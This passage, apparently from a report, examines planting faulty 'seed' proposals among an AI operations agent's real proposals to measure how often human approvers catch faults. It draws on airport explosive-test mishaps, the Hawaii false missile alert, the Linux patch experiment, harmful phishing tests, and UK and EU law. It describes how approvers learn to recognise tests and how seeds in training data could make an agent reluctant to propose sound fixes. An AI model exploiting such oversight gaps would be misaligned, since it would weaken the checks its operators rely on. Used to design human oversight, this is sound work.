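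Experts re-examining approvals would face the same problem. If they miss half of the known faults mixed into their sample, the real number of missed faults is probably about double what they report. The automated system in the trial did better than people, missing 34% of the abnormal slides it re-examined. A team might therefore use a separate AI model to select approvals for the experts, but it would need to include some randomly chosen approvals to see what the model had missed.

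A team could also look briefly at every approval. In *Role of re-screening of cervical smears in internal quality control* (Baker, Melcher and Smith, 1995), a rapid second look at 117,890 negative smears found far more missed cases than re-examining a random 10%. In an operations team, a colleague could spend 15 seconds on each approval, checking only that the target matches the graph. This would catch obvious mistakes but measure the miss rate poorly. *Detection of false negative Pap smears by rapid reviewing*, which pools 14 studies, found an abnormality in 0.18% of the slides reviewed and put the miss rate of the original screening at 2.0%. The study by Yobs and colleagues put it at 30%. The rapid-review estimate is probably lower in part because a quick look also misses difficult cases.

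Seeds provide many more faults per hour of expert time than re-examining past approvals does, and their right answers are known, but they may be easier to catch than the agent's real mistakes. Re-examination finds real mistakes, but slowly and imperfectly. A team with limited time could plant seeds every week and re-examine approvals once or twice a year, mainly to check that the planted faults still resemble the real ones its approvers miss.

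### Redesigning or removing the approval step

Seed results are most useful for decisions about the approval process, which need only a team's pooled results. To compare two approval screens, a team could assign proposals to them at random and plant seeds from the same library in both. Even if the seeds are easier to catch than real faults, they are equally easy on both screens. With about 80 seeds per screen, the team would probably detect a difference between catch rates of 60% and 80%. It would also need to compare false rejections. Engineers' confidence in a new screen can't replace these measurements, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found with their web-browsing agent.

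A very low catch rate is a good reason to replace an approval step. Suppose a team catches 4 of 80 seeds. The confidence interval runs from 2% to 12%, so if 10 of 1,000 proposals are faulty, approvers stop about one fault at most. To do that, they interrupt their work 1,000 times and probably delay some sound fixes. Easy seeds or telltale marks would have raised the catch rate, so the approvers probably do even worse with real faults. The main alternative explanation for a low rate is that the seeds were unfairly hard, so an expert panel has to test them first.

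A high catch rate is weaker evidence for keeping things as they are. If approvers catch 76 of 80 planted proposals, they may be reading carefully, but the proposals may be too easy to catch, or the approvers may be reading carefully only because they expect a test.

A low catch rate shows that approvers are not providing protection, but not that protection is unnecessary. Whether it is needed depends on how often the agent is wrong and how much damage its mistakes do, which the team has to estimate from real faults. If the agent sometimes proposes switching to an outdated database, the team should add an automatic check before removing the approver.

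It is often better to ask for fewer approvals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft told a US government consultation that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. Microsoft sells agents and benefits if they interrupt customers less, but *Oversight Has a Capacity* independently concludes, from a model of reviewer fatigue, that sending more actions for approval can make a system less safe. A team could test this by sending some randomly chosen approvers every proposal and others only the consequential ones. Both groups would receive the same kinds of planted proposals among the consequential ones, so the team could see whether a shorter queue raises the catch rate for those.

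If the approvers know how to read the evidence but still approve the planted proposals, the team might change who approves. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the person overseeing an agent should not be someone who benefits from approval. An engineer who can go back to bed once the restart goes through benefits, so the team could have someone else review proposals at night and compare the catch rates.

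### Retraining a team or a person

A team can decide whether to train all its approvers on one kind of fault using few planted proposals, if the weakness is large. Suppose approvers catch 18 of 20 proposals with the wrong target but only 6 of 20 with stale evidence. The confidence intervals for the two catch rates are 70% to 97% and 15% to 52%. They don't overlap, so the team has good reason to practise checking the dates on graphs. It should still look at several different examples of stale evidence, in case one badly designed proposal caused most of the misses.

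Decisions about one person need more care. An approver who catches 80% of faults will still miss one planted proposal in five on average. A single miss justifies showing the approver what they overlooked, which takes little effort and does no harm if the miss was bad luck, but it doesn't justify compulsory retraining.

Extreme scores can be informative even with few seeds. An approver who catches 1 of 10 has an interval from 2% to 40%, well below a team average of 80%. A score of 5 out of 10 is much weaker evidence of a low catch rate, particularly if a manager picked it out because it was the lowest on the team. Among 50 approvers who all have a true catch rate of 80%, one or two will catch five or fewer of their ten seeds by chance.

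A manager who sees such a score could give the approver more seeds before deciding anything, and judge only the new results. The approver was singled out because the first ten results were poor, so including those would make the approver look worse than they are. If the approver misses most of the new seeds too, replaying one of the missed proposals in a training session, with plenty of time, would help to show why. An approver who still can't find the fault needs teaching, but if they find it at once, the manager should look at their workload and hours.

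## What can go wrong when fakes are mixed with real work?

Every planted proposal is a false recommendation in a live system, and someone has to remove it afterwards. Police forces and security firms have run similar tests with real explosives and lifelike dummies, and several times have failed to retrieve them. Most of the mistakes were simple lapses in record-keeping and communication, which an operations team could easily repeat.

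### Explosives in a stranger's luggage

On 2 January 2010, Slovak police at Poprad-Tatry airport hid bomb components in nine passengers' bags to keep their sniffer dogs in practice. One bag contained two components. According to the interior ministry's account in CBS News' *Slovaks*, the dog found one, but the officer in charge was busy and failed to remove the other. The bag flew to Dublin with 90 grams of plastic explosive inside. A ministerial answer published by Ireland's parliament, the Oireachtas (2010), confirms that the cause was an error during a security exercise.

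The attempt to recall the explosive went wrong too. The head of the Slovak border police says in The Irish Times' *Message about explosives on jet sent to baggage handlers* that the officer told the airport but not his own superiors, who would have postponed the flight. The pilot knew and took off anyway. The airport then sent a telex to a baggage-handling company in Dublin that receives hundreds of such messages a day. The Irish Times' *Slovak telex said no threat from explosive* reports that the message called the sample "not dangerous" and that the company's staff thought the sample was an imitation. Three days after the flight, Irish police raided the passenger's flat and held him for several hours, at first believing he might be a terrorist.

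The check that failed was meant to confirm that the police had removed everything they put into a bag. A planted database switch can be in several places at once, such as the approval queue, the incident's chat thread and the notes an engineer leaves for the next shift, so rejecting it in the queue removes only one copy. The seeding software should list every place the seed has reached and keep the test open until someone has removed or labelled each copy. If a copy escapes the test, the organiser should phone the on-call lead and say exactly which action to cancel, because a message in a busy channel may be overlooked, as the telex was.

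In December 2004, French police lost a bag in which they had planted explosives at Charles de Gaulle airport. According to the Mail & Guardian's *Careless French bomb squad causes terror alert* (2004), officers slipped 150 grams of plastic explosive into a randomly chosen blue bag that was waiting to be loaded. HeraldNet's *Missing explosives could be anywhere* reports that one dog found it, but police lost track of the bag when they went to fetch a second. The bag could have been on any of about 100 flights. Authorities searched aircraft in Los Angeles and New York and found nothing.

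Custody failed here because nobody stayed with the bag while the airport's ordinary machinery carried it away. Proposals can also move automatically. If an approver doesn't respond, the queue may pass the proposal to a second approver or open a ticket with another team, under a number that isn't linked to the seed in the seeding software. Each copy therefore needs to carry the seed's hidden ID, and an automatic transfer should cancel the test, although the team then won't learn whether the second approver would have caught the fault.

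Test items that nobody finds are especially easy to lose. The Irish Times' *French police 'lose' explosives at airport* describes an incident at Marseille airport in which dogs failed to find a 100-gram block of explosive and the officers who hid it had apparently forgotten where it was. The equivalent in an approval queue is a planted proposal that the approver accepts. Colleagues may act on it because nobody has identified it as wrong, so it needs the most careful cleanup.

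French police stopped hiding explosives in passengers' luggage, according to Northern Nevada Business Weekly's *French police to change training method after bag with explosives lost*. The Slovak Spectator's *Slovak Interior Minister says real explosives no longer used for trainings* (2010) reports that Slovakia also banned the practice but kept training its dogs. A reader commenting on Schneier (2004), *How Not to Test Airport Security*, suggested that police use their own bags, with a radio transmitter inside. An operations team can do something similar by planting seeds only on spare databases that no customer uses. A lost seed then does little damage, but the test is less realistic.

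### A dummy bomb that someone had signed off

In 2016 a security contractor hid 14 devices at Old Trafford, Manchester United's football stadium, to test dog handlers. Four days later, shortly before a match, a member of staff found one taped inside a toilet cubicle. Juneau Empire's *Fake bomb at Man United sparks renewed security fears* reports that police called it "incredibly lifelike". Staff and police cleared the 75,000-seat stadium, the club called off the match, and army specialists blew up the dummy.

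According to the club's statement in BBC News' *Old Trafford evacuation*, the contractor had signed off all 14 devices as recovered. The signature was supposed to represent a physical check, and that check failed. An organiser could similarly mark a seed in an approval queue as "removed" without looking for it. A safer system would search the queue, chat threads, incident records and the agent's stored notes for the seed's hidden ID, and close the test only when the search finds no unlabelled copy. The test stays just as realistic as long as approvers can't run the search themselves.

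The club also said its dogs could not have detected the device on match day, because it contained no explosive. A leftover seed could get past ordinary safeguards in the same way. If the seed only describes a database switch, an automatic check that blocks dangerous commands has no command to block. The danger comes later, when an engineer reads the description and types the real command.

### A drill that sent a real alarm

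A drill in Hawaii caused harm because someone apparently mistook it for a real emergency. On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency wrongly warned people across the state by phone, television and radio that a ballistic missile was on its way. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) presented the preliminary findings of the US communications regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC).

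The agency regularly ran missile drills without telling its warning officers beforehand. That morning the night supervisor decided to test the day shift as it came on duty. The day supervisor thought the drill was for the departing night shift, and was in the wrong place to supervise it. The night supervisor then phoned the day shift, pretending to be from the military's Pacific Command, and played a recording. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but also included "this is not a drill", a sentence from the script for a real attack.

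One officer later reported hearing the second phrase but not the first. The officer picked the live alert from a menu that also contained test alerts. The software displayed the prompt "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?", as it would have for a test, and the officer clicked yes.

It is unclear whether the officer believed the missile was real. The FCC had not been able to interview the officer, so Wiley leaves open the possibility that the officer knew it was a drill and chose the wrong menu item. The state's own inquiry, *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* (Oliveira, 2018), blames weak management controls, poor software design and human factors. It also reports that the officer had confused drills with real events at least twice before. A clearer menu would help if an officer chose the wrong item but not if the officer mistook a drill for a real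 attack, while a second person could catch either error. In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, McGinnis (2018) told a Senate committee that a second officer's sign-off would have prevented the alert, because only one person thought the threat was real.

The agency had run through the missile checklist successfully 26 times before. That record is weak reassurance, because it is compatible with a failure rate of up to 11% at 95% confidence. The same is true for a team whose first 26 planted proposals cause no trouble.

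The agency discovered its mistake within minutes but had no correction prepared. It cancelled the alert at 8:12, which stopped further copies from going out but did not notify the public. The official correction reached phones and televisions 38 minutes after the alert. McGinnis said the FCC would recommend sending corrections through the same systems as the false alert. For a planted proposal, this means writing the correction before the test starts and sending it to everyone who saw the fake, including people who joined the chat thread or received a page.

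Some of the lessons from Hawaii are harder to apply. The FCC found that other alert software uses watermarks or colours to distinguish tests from live alerts, but an approver who saw a watermark would know the proposal was fake. In a catch trial, the execution block has to separate fakes from real proposals out of the approver's sight. Avoiding shift changes, as Oliveira recommended for missile drills, also helps, but the team then doesn't learn how well approvers catch faulty proposals at those times, when a tired engineer may be particularly likely to approve one without reading it.

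### Real proposals mistaken for tests

Fowlkes told Congress in *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings* (2018) that the false missile alert had made alerts less credible, which could be dangerous in a real emergency. That is plausible, though Fowlkes gave no evidence of how many people would ignore the next warning.

An engineer who mistakes a real faulty proposal in the approval queue for a test may do no immediate harm, because they still reject it. But they may not tell anyone that the agent tried, for example, to switch the payroll database by mistake, and the agent could then make the same proposal to a less attentive colleague that night. A simple remedy is to send the engineer a message after every rejection to tell them whether the proposal was a test and, if it was real, to ask them to report the fault. This adds a little work to each rejection.

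A more dangerous mistake is to approve a suspected test out of curiosity, trusting the execution block to stop it, because the proposal will run if it is real. An engineer might also reject a sound but unusual fix because it looks planted, and so prolong an outage.

After the evacuation, Manchester United's executive vice-chairman said that the club could not have assumed the device was left over from training, and would do the same again. Approvers likewise need to treat every proposal as real until they are told it was planted, and never to approve one because they suspect a test. This rule does not make the test less realistic, but it works only if approvers follow it under pressure.

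### How reviewers learn to spot tests

Companies that pay many people online to do small tasks, such as labelling photographs, often hide questions with known answers among the real ones. Writing these questions takes effort, so companies reuse them. A test photograph may reach hundreds of workers while an ordinary one reaches only a few, so workers who tell each other which photographs they were shown can identify the tests.

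Checco, Bates and Demartini (2018), in *All That Glitters Is Gold*, built a system that automates this comparison. A browser plug-in sends information about each worker's questions to a shared server, which flags the likely tests. They tried the detection on existing data from a website that distributes such tasks. The results suggest that workers could identify the tests, but they don't show how carefully workers would then answer the other questions.

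Approvers could recognise seeds without special software by comparing the proposals they've seen. If eight engineers share a queue and each real proposal goes to only one of them, a proposal that two engineers remember is probably a seed. Retiring each seed after its first reveal prevents this but requires writing many more seeds. Engineers could still notice a pattern, such as planted proposals always naming the wrong database, though varying the faults helps. Banning engineers from discussing seeds would also stop them from learning from each other. Those who warn each other about outdated graphs, for example, may catch more of the real proposals that rely on them.

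Approvers can end up looking for signs of a test instead of looking for faults, because it is quicker and may be better rewarded. Suppose 2.5% of proposals are planted fakes and another 1% are real proposals with faults. More than two thirds of the faulty proposals an approver sees are then fakes. If managers notice missed fakes but rarely discover missed real faults, an approver can protect their score by learning what fakes look like and looking less carefully at the graphs.

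The catch rate may not show that an approver is recognising the tests. Suppose an approver recognises 60% of planted faults by some telltale mark and, without a mark, catches only 30% of faults. This approver catches 72% of planted faults (60% plus 30% of the remaining 40%) but only 30% of real ones. Another approver who never recognises a test and catches 72% of all faults would have the same catch rate on planted faults.

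One remedy is to remove the differences that give planted proposals away. If planted proposals appear two seconds late because extra software has to prepare them, the team can delay real ones by the same amount. If the seeding software leaves odd formatting, the team can run every proposal through the same formatting step before anyone signs or displays it. This makes the tests more realistic, but a fault in the shared step could hold up genuine fixes.

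An operations team can also give approvers no credit for recognising a test unless they name the fault. At the Houston laboratory, gift cards for spotting mock cases made analysts hyperaware of being tested. The team could instead ask a few volunteers to search old fakes for telltale marks, which would show it how to disguise future fakes better without encouraging everyone on call to look for tests.

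### Minutes lost during an outage

If each of eight approvers sees one seed a week and spends six minutes on it, the real proposals queued behind those seeds wait a total of 48 minutes a week, or about 42 hours a year. This hardly matters for routine updates, but if all the delays fell during outages, customers could be without the service for up to 42 more hours a year.

Planting seeds only in work that isn't urgent avoids most of this harm but leaves approvals during outages untested. A compromise is to let the agent's real fix go first and plant the seed in a follow-up step, such as restarting a second server after the service has recovered. The seed then doesn't delay the main repair for customers, but the engineer is under less pressure by that point, so the result is still a poor guide to what happens in the worst minutes of an outage.

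The delay can also affect people who aren't being tested. In Hawaii, so many people called the emergency agency that some could not get through. A convincing planted proposal might lead an engineer to wake a database specialist. Revealing the test as soon as the engineer escalates it would spare the specialist, but the team wouldn't find out what the specialist would have said.

### Fakes in the incident record

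Fakes left in the records can mislead people later. Six months after a test, an engineer looking up earlier database slowdowns may find an entry showing that a colleague approved a switch to an outdated copy. The engineer could take this as a precedent, or blame the colleague for losing orders that never existed. Managers may also think the agent is getting worse if a monthly report counts rejected fakes as its errors.

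Planted proposals have to look genuine in the incident history, because approvers often check it while they decide and a missing entry would give the fake away. Until the test is revealed, anyone else who consults the record can be misled. Revealing the test immediately limits this period to a few minutes. Saving the reveals for a monthly meeting gives approvers less chance to learn what the fakes look like, but leaves false entries in place for weeks.

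After the reveal, the entry needs a clear label. The Slovak telex correctly described the explosive as material for training dogs, but its readers still drew the wrong conclusion. "Test item" could be just as ambiguous. A better label would be "The test team planted this proposal. The agent never proposed this switch, and nobody carried it out."

Deleting the entry would leave colleagues' replies in the thread unexplained and make the testing programme harder to review. Oliveira found that the Hawaii agency's records were too poor to show exactly how often staff had practised the missile procedure, or which shift had done so. A separate log of planted proposals that only the test team and its auditors can read avoids that problem without helping approvers recognise the next test.

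### Tests in the agent's training data

If developers train an agent on approvals, an approved seed can teach it to propose the mistake the engineer was supposed to catch. A rejected seed can also mislead the agent, because it replaced a sound proposal under the same incident number. If the training software matches decisions to incidents, it may record the engineer's rejection against the sound proposal, and the agent will learn to avoid a good fix.

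Even a correctly matched rejection can mislead an agent trained on it. After training on many rejected database switches, the agent might become reluctant to propose one even when the main database has failed. The proportion of bad switches in its training data would reflect the test team's choices, not how often switches are a bad idea.

Excluding the seeds is necessary but may not be enough. An engineer who has just missed one might reject the next few sound proposals out of caution, and the agent would learn from those rejections too. Developers could leave out each approver's decisions for an hour or so after revealing a seed to them. At one seed per approver per week, this would discard little data. The exclusion has to cover the agent's stored notes as well.

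Hiding tests from the agent makes them less realistic. If an engineer asks the agent to explain a planted proposal, the agent either has no record of making it or has to learn about the fake to answer. A temporary copy of the agent can answer instead, and the team can delete that copy and its notes after revealing the test. This lets the engineer discuss the proposal as usual, but the team has to keep another system away from live controls.

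### Graphs that engineers stop believing

If tests sometimes use falsified graphs, engineers may start to doubt real ones. During an outage, they might waste minutes confirming a reading by other means, or dismiss a true warning. Telling engineers afterward that a graph was false can correct that one error, but it also reminds them that the next graph could be false.

Hawaii's drill recording created a similar problem because it included the phrase "this is not a drill." Staff who learn that the phrase can appear in drills have less reason to believe it in a real attack. Oliveira recommended removing it from practice messages. An operations team could likewise reserve one channel for real emergencies, such as a phone call from the incident commander, and promise never to imitate it in a test. The team should use it sparingly, because otherwise engineers could treat every proposal that arrives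 without a call as a possible test.

The team can also promise engineers that its tests will never alter the evidence. A test could still attach an outdated graph, such as a real one from yesterday, as long as it shows its true date. But the team then can't use live work to test whether approvers notice invented readings or a broken sensor. It can put those faults into replays, where engineers know that everything on the screen is part of an exercise.

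## When is it fair and lawful to test approvers without warning?

To find out how an engineer reviews proposals on an ordinary day, a company has to mislead that engineer for a few minutes. It can do this fairly if it tells approvers in advance that it runs such tests, keeps only the timing secret, and doesn't use individual scores for pay or discipline. UK and EU laws restrict how a company records and judges each engineer's performance, but they have little to do with the deception itself.

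### Who gains and who loses from a surprise

Customers of an online shop can lose their orders if an engineer approves a switch to an outdated database. They can't see whether the engineer reads the evidence, so they depend on the company to check. An announced test may not tell the company much, because an engineer who knows a fake will arrive before ten o'clock can read everything carefully until ten. The evidence is mixed. The forensic laboratories in the 1977 study did worse on disguised tests, but the BMJ's peer reviewers did about equally well whether or not the test was disguised.

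Surprise tests can also protect engineers. After a faulty proposal causes a real accident, the log shows who approved it, but it may not show that the engineer had 60 other proposals to read that night. If tests had already shown that nobody on the night shift catches such faults, the engineer could point to those results. The company would also have had a reason to change the shift before the accident.

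The most obvious objection is that these tests deceive staff. Engineers have to act quickly on what their colleagues and tools tell them, and they may do so less readily if their employer sometimes lies to them. Tests can also cause anxiety. CREST's *Phishing your staff* describes a laboratory experiment in which simulated phishing had training benefits, but some types harmed people's wellbeing. It also warns that fear of punishment can stop staff from reporting security incidents. ITPro's *How to patch your security without unravelling the relationship with your staff* reports German research that links phishing tests to staff trusting their employer less and having less confidence in their own abilities.

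A company could also end up blaming people for a badly designed job. People tend to miss rare faults when they review hundreds of proposals that are nearly all sound, so an approver's misses partly result from how the company set up the work.

### The faulty patches sent to Linux

Linux is an operating system that runs many of the world's servers. Contributors propose code changes, called patches, to the maintainers of its core, the kernel, who decide whether to accept them. In August 2020, University of Minnesota researchers sent the maintainers patches that fixed a small problem but deliberately introduced a new bug. Cook (2021), a member of the Linux Foundation's technical advisory board, says in a mailing-list reply that the researchers used false identities.

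A leading security conference accepted the researchers' paper about the experiment, and the conference's programme committee later investigated. According to its statement, IEEE S&P (2021), the two email accounts had sent five patches: three faulty, one valid and one unrelated to the study. The maintainers accepted none of the faulty patches, but not necessarily because they had noticed the bugs. The committee concluded that the experiment gave no convincing evidence for the paper's main claims. The researchers had therefore deceived the maintainers without learning much about how well maintainers review code.

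The ethics review came too late, after the paper had been accepted. The researchers posted a summary of the paper on Twitter in November 2020, and several people objected. Linderud, Torres-Arias and two colleagues told the conference in *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication* that they saw no sign of ethics approval, and that members of the kernel's core team seemed never to have heard of the study. The conference chairs then asked the researchers to consult their university's ethics board. The board decided that the study was not research on human subjects, and the chairs kept the paper.

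In its statement the following May, the committee called this a mistake, because researchers should consult the board before running an experiment. It also found that the researchers had given the board too little detail. Its main ethical concerns were the deception, the failure to debrief the maintainers, and the risk of introducing bugs into critical software.

People disagreed about who should have reviewed the plan. Times Higher Education's *Minnesota seeks rethink on computing ethics after Linux sting* (2021) quotes Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading maintainer, who was unhappy to learn only afterwards that researchers had experimented on him. Michael Oakes, the university's incoming head of research, replied that computer science departments, not ethics boards, should oversee such work. Most companies have no ethics board, so a company planning to plant faulty proposals could ask someone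 outside the test team to review the full plan, including sample proposals, before the first one goes out.

In April 2021, after the same research group sent five more patches, Kroah-Hartman suspected another experiment and banned the whole university from contributing. University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) says that the group sent these patches in good faith for a different project, though it concedes that they were of poor quality. The earlier experiment had used three faulty patches, but according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*, the advisory board had to re-review 435 contributions linked to the university.

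Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew their paper on 26 April. They wrote that they did not want to benefit from an improper study or have others copy its method. The committee had been planning to vote on retracting the paper.

### Why the researchers didn't ask

*An open letter to the Linux community* (University of Minnesota, 2021) explains that if the researchers had asked for permission, the maintainers "would be on the lookout" for the faulty patches. This is also the main argument for testing approvers without warning.

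The conference committee thought the researchers could have learned as much or more from a controlled experiment on a simulated software project. In their withdrawal letter, Wu and Lu suggested that researchers get community leaders to approve their goals and methods beforehand. The Linux kernel documentation's *Researcher Guidelines* now go further and require the explicit agreement of the individual developers involved. According to the guidelines, developers who accept patches from strangers consent to good-faith contributions but not to deliberately flawed ones.

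Planting faulty proposals at work differs from the Linux experiment in important ways. One reader of *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), an article on the news site LWN, commented that the patches were like the fake phishing emails their employer sends. Another replied that someone senior would have authorised those emails, and that staff would probably have accepted the terms for using the company's systems. An employer also pays for the time its tests take and can stop a planted proposal from running if someone approves it. But a director's signature doesn't show that the approvers agreed to the test.

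### Agreeing to the programme but not to each test

Airport screeners know that their machines will show them projected weapons, but not in which bags. A company could tell its approvers something similar:

> About one routine proposal in 40 is a test. We never test during an outage, and we tell you about each test as soon as you respond. Your manager doesn't see your results, and we don't use them for pay, promotion or discipline. You can pause the tests at any time without giving a reason.

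The Minnesota researchers feared that a warning would spoil their experiment, and in a single test it might have. In a permanent programme, warned approvers would have to watch for fakes all year. Unless they learned to spot fakes by telltale marks, they could only do that by reading every proposal, which is their job. The catch rate would measure how carefully they read when they know that tests happen, which is what the company needs to know if the programme never ends.

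It is harder to ensure that approvers freely agree to be tested. An engineer who would lose an on-call allowance by refusing has little choice. It helps to give approvers the right to pause their participation, and to offer an alternative such as scheduled replays of old incidents. But if the least careful approvers pause most often, the team's catch rate will look too high, so the company should report both the catch rate and how many people have paused.

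The notice also doesn't cover everyone a test may affect. The conference committee was divided over whether the Linux study directly experimented on people, but it had no doubt that the study violated the autonomy of people who were not its direct subjects. In an approval queue, such people might include customers waiting for a repair, or a database specialist whom a worried approver wakes at night. They haven't agreed to the tests, so the company has to protect them through test design, mainly by planting seeds only in work that isn't urgent.

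### When the content of a test does the harm

Approvers' agreement to a testing programme doesn't make every test acceptable. On 14 December 2020, hundreds of employees of the web company GoDaddy received an email promising a $650 bonus in place of the annual holiday party, which the company could not hold because of the pandemic. Two days later, about 500 people who had responded learned that they had failed a phishing test and had to retake a training course. The company had laid off or reassigned hundreds of people that year, according to the Copper Courier's *GoDaddy Employees Were Told They Were Getting a Holiday Bonus* (2020).

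GoDaddy told these employees to *retake* the course, so they had presumably taken it before and may well have known that phishing tests happened. That didn't make the false bonus any less hurtful. The test may also have been unfairly hard, because The Copper Courier reports that the email came from a godaddy.com address, which would have reassured a careful employee who checked it.

GoDaddy apologised for the test. A spokesman said that the email mimicked real attacks but that the company needed to be more sensitive, according to an AFP report carried by Gadgets 360. Criminals do promise fake bonuses, but staff have good reason to believe such a promise when their employer makes it, and they will still be working there after it turns out to be false. Three months earlier, the newspaper company Tribune Publishing had promised its staff bonuses of $5,000 to $10,000 in a similar test. It later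 called the topic "misleading and insensitive".

A phishing test at the University of California, Santa Cruz, frightened people. On 18 August 2024, the university's information security team sent an email with the subject line "Emergency Notification: Ebola Virus Case on Campus". According to Lookout Santa Cruz, the email claimed that an employee had caught the virus after visiting South Africa. The university's health centre corrected the claim the same day in UC Santa Cruz's *Phishing email with misleading health information* (2024).

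CyberMaterial's *University apologizes for phishing email* reports that the link led to a page explaining that the email was a test. People who passed by not clicking could therefore go on believing that there was Ebola on campus. The university's security chief acknowledged in his apology that the email had undermined trust in public health messages. In *Update on phishing scams and cybersecurity*, Hughey (2024) told staff that the team had based the email on a real incident and was reviewing its processes.

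Planted proposals can be hard to catch without being cruel. An outdated graph, for example, is easy to miss but doesn't frighten anyone. A company doesn't need to plant a proposal that blames the approver for an outage, names a colleague as the suspect in a theft, or warns that a hospital has lost access to its patient records. It could identify many bad proposals by asking a few engineers from another team whether they would resent each one after learning it was fake.

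If a test causes harm, the company should first correct the false information for everyone who saw it, then explain what the test was for, cancel any penalty and say what it will change. The Minnesota researchers eventually did much of this. They apologised unconditionally, disclosed how they had run the experiment and promised to consult the community in future. On 9 May 2021, less than three weeks after the ban, Cook thanked them for the apology and welcomed plans to work together.

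### Who should see the scores, and what should follow

Approvers can learn from their own results even when there are too few to judge their performance. The reveal after each test gives them this feedback privately. Managers need the team's results because they decide how many people are on call and which proposals need approval. But a report on a small team can identify individuals. If only one engineer worked nights in March, the night shift's catch rate is that engineer's score. The Minnesota researchers faced a similar problem when kernel developers asked to see the faulty patches. Publishing them would have revealed which maintainers had responded, so the researchers first sought the maintainers' consent.

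Basing pay or discipline on the scores would be unfair, because at one seed a week the scores take years to become reliable enough. If a company disciplined anyone who missed two or more seeds in a quarter, an approver who catches 80% of seeds would break the rule in about 77% of quarters. Even an approver who catches 95% would break it in about 14% of quarters, and would have a 44% chance of breaking it at least once in a year.

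Punishment would also give approvers a reason to reject or escalate anything slightly unusual, which would delay sound repairs. They might stop admitting that they had pressed the wrong button, even though such reports could help the company fix the screen.

But a company can't ignore someone who misses 18 of 20 planted proposals, since customers depend on that person. One solution is to let a trained colleague outside the approver's management chain see individual results. If a second set of planted proposals confirms the problem, that colleague could arrange training or take the approver off reviews for a while, with no loss of pay. The company should reserve discipline for deliberate abuse, such as writing a script that presses Approve automatically, and should prove the abuse from records other than the test results.

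Managers should be accountable too. A manager who sends one approver 40 proposals an hour allows 90 seconds for each, however careful the approver is. Reports should therefore show the catch rate next to the number of proposals and shift length. Before the programme starts, management could commit to a response if the team catches fewer than 60% of 80 seeds, such as adding an approver or cutting the number of proposals. Managers who approve large changes themselves should receive seeds under the same rules, from someone who doesn't report to them.

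### What the UK regulator says

The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, describes its "mystery shopping exercises" only briefly: "deliberately misleading information is provided if the human disagrees with the AI".

Read literally, this means the misleading information comes after the reviewer's objection. But "if" could also mean "to see whether". In that case, the organisation would give the reviewer misleading information first and see whether they disagree with the AI, which is much closer to planting a faulty proposal. The ICO doesn't say which it means, or who should provide the information.

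The ICO says the exercises ensure that reviewers' input is meaningful, but lists them under a different aim, that of stopping reviewers from introducing errors into an AI system's future decisions. It includes them among the "options to consider", not the ways to meet its expectations. A company could fairly conclude that the ICO doesn't object in principle to misleading reviewers, but not that it has approved any particular test.

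The ICO is also rewriting its guidance on automated decisions and published a draft, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March. The consultation's end date was 29 May, according to Inside Privacy (2026), a law firm's blog, and the ICO's website still presented the guidance as a draft in June. Neither the draft's list of topics nor Inside Privacy's summary mentions mystery shopping. The idea comes from separate guidance on human review, which is still on the ICO's website, so this doesn't mean the ICO has abandoned it.

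The draft covers decisions about people that have a legal or similarly significant effect and involve no meaningful human review. It doesn't cover restarting prod-api, because that isn't a decision about a person. But Inside Privacy gives the example of freezing a bank account, which could seriously affect some customers. An operations agent might propose this in response to suspected fraud. If the approver accepts such proposals without reading them, the law may treat the decisions as fully automated. The bank would then have to tell customers about the decision, let them contest it and offer human intervention. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, which concerns recruitment, says employers can choose between meaningful human review and these safeguards.

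Organisations' own accounts of how they review AI outputs may be unreliable. The draft's impact assessment, ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), cites research in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs. But when the ICO examined recruitment, it found that many employers described their tools as supporting human decisions when often no human was meaningfully involved. A catch rate would be better evidence than an employer's description, although the ICO doesn't require one.

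Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) quotes the ICO's view that reviewers must be confident that they won't be penalised for overriding the AI. Companies therefore need to be careful when they score approvers on false rejections. The false rejection rate is useful for judging a team, but an approver who loses pay over wrong rejections has a reason to approve everything. The ICO also expects organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload and enough time, so the manager's decisions are part of the assessment too.

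### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it goes wrong, override its output, stop it, and remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine too much. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires testing overseers with planted faults, but if they caught few of those faults, that would suggest the oversight isn't working.

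Many operations agents fall outside these rules because the Act's high-risk class covers only particular products and uses, such as medical devices, hiring and credit scoring. An agent that restarts an online shop's database isn't in that class, even if its mistakes could cost the shop a lot of money.

The main exception is for safety components of critical infrastructure, which includes electricity and water supplies and some digital infrastructure. The Act's introductory text gives the example of systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres. An agent that manages those alarms could therefore be high-risk, but one that restarts customers' applications in the same building probably isn't.

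The high-risk rules don't apply yet, because the EU postponed their original start date of August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring and critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

### When the scoring tool is itself high-risk

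The tool that scores approvers could be high-risk even if the operations agent isn't. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI systems that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. A simple program that uses fixed rules to count the planted proposals approvers reject probably isn't an AI system under the Act. But a language model that uses approvers' comments to score each person on whether they understood the fault probably is, and its purpose is to evaluate workers.

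The Act exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, and EU law defines *profiling* to include automated analysis of someone's performance at work. A tool that scores individual approvers would therefore probably not qualify. A tool that only checks the spelling in seeds wouldn't need the exemption, because it doesn't evaluate anyone.

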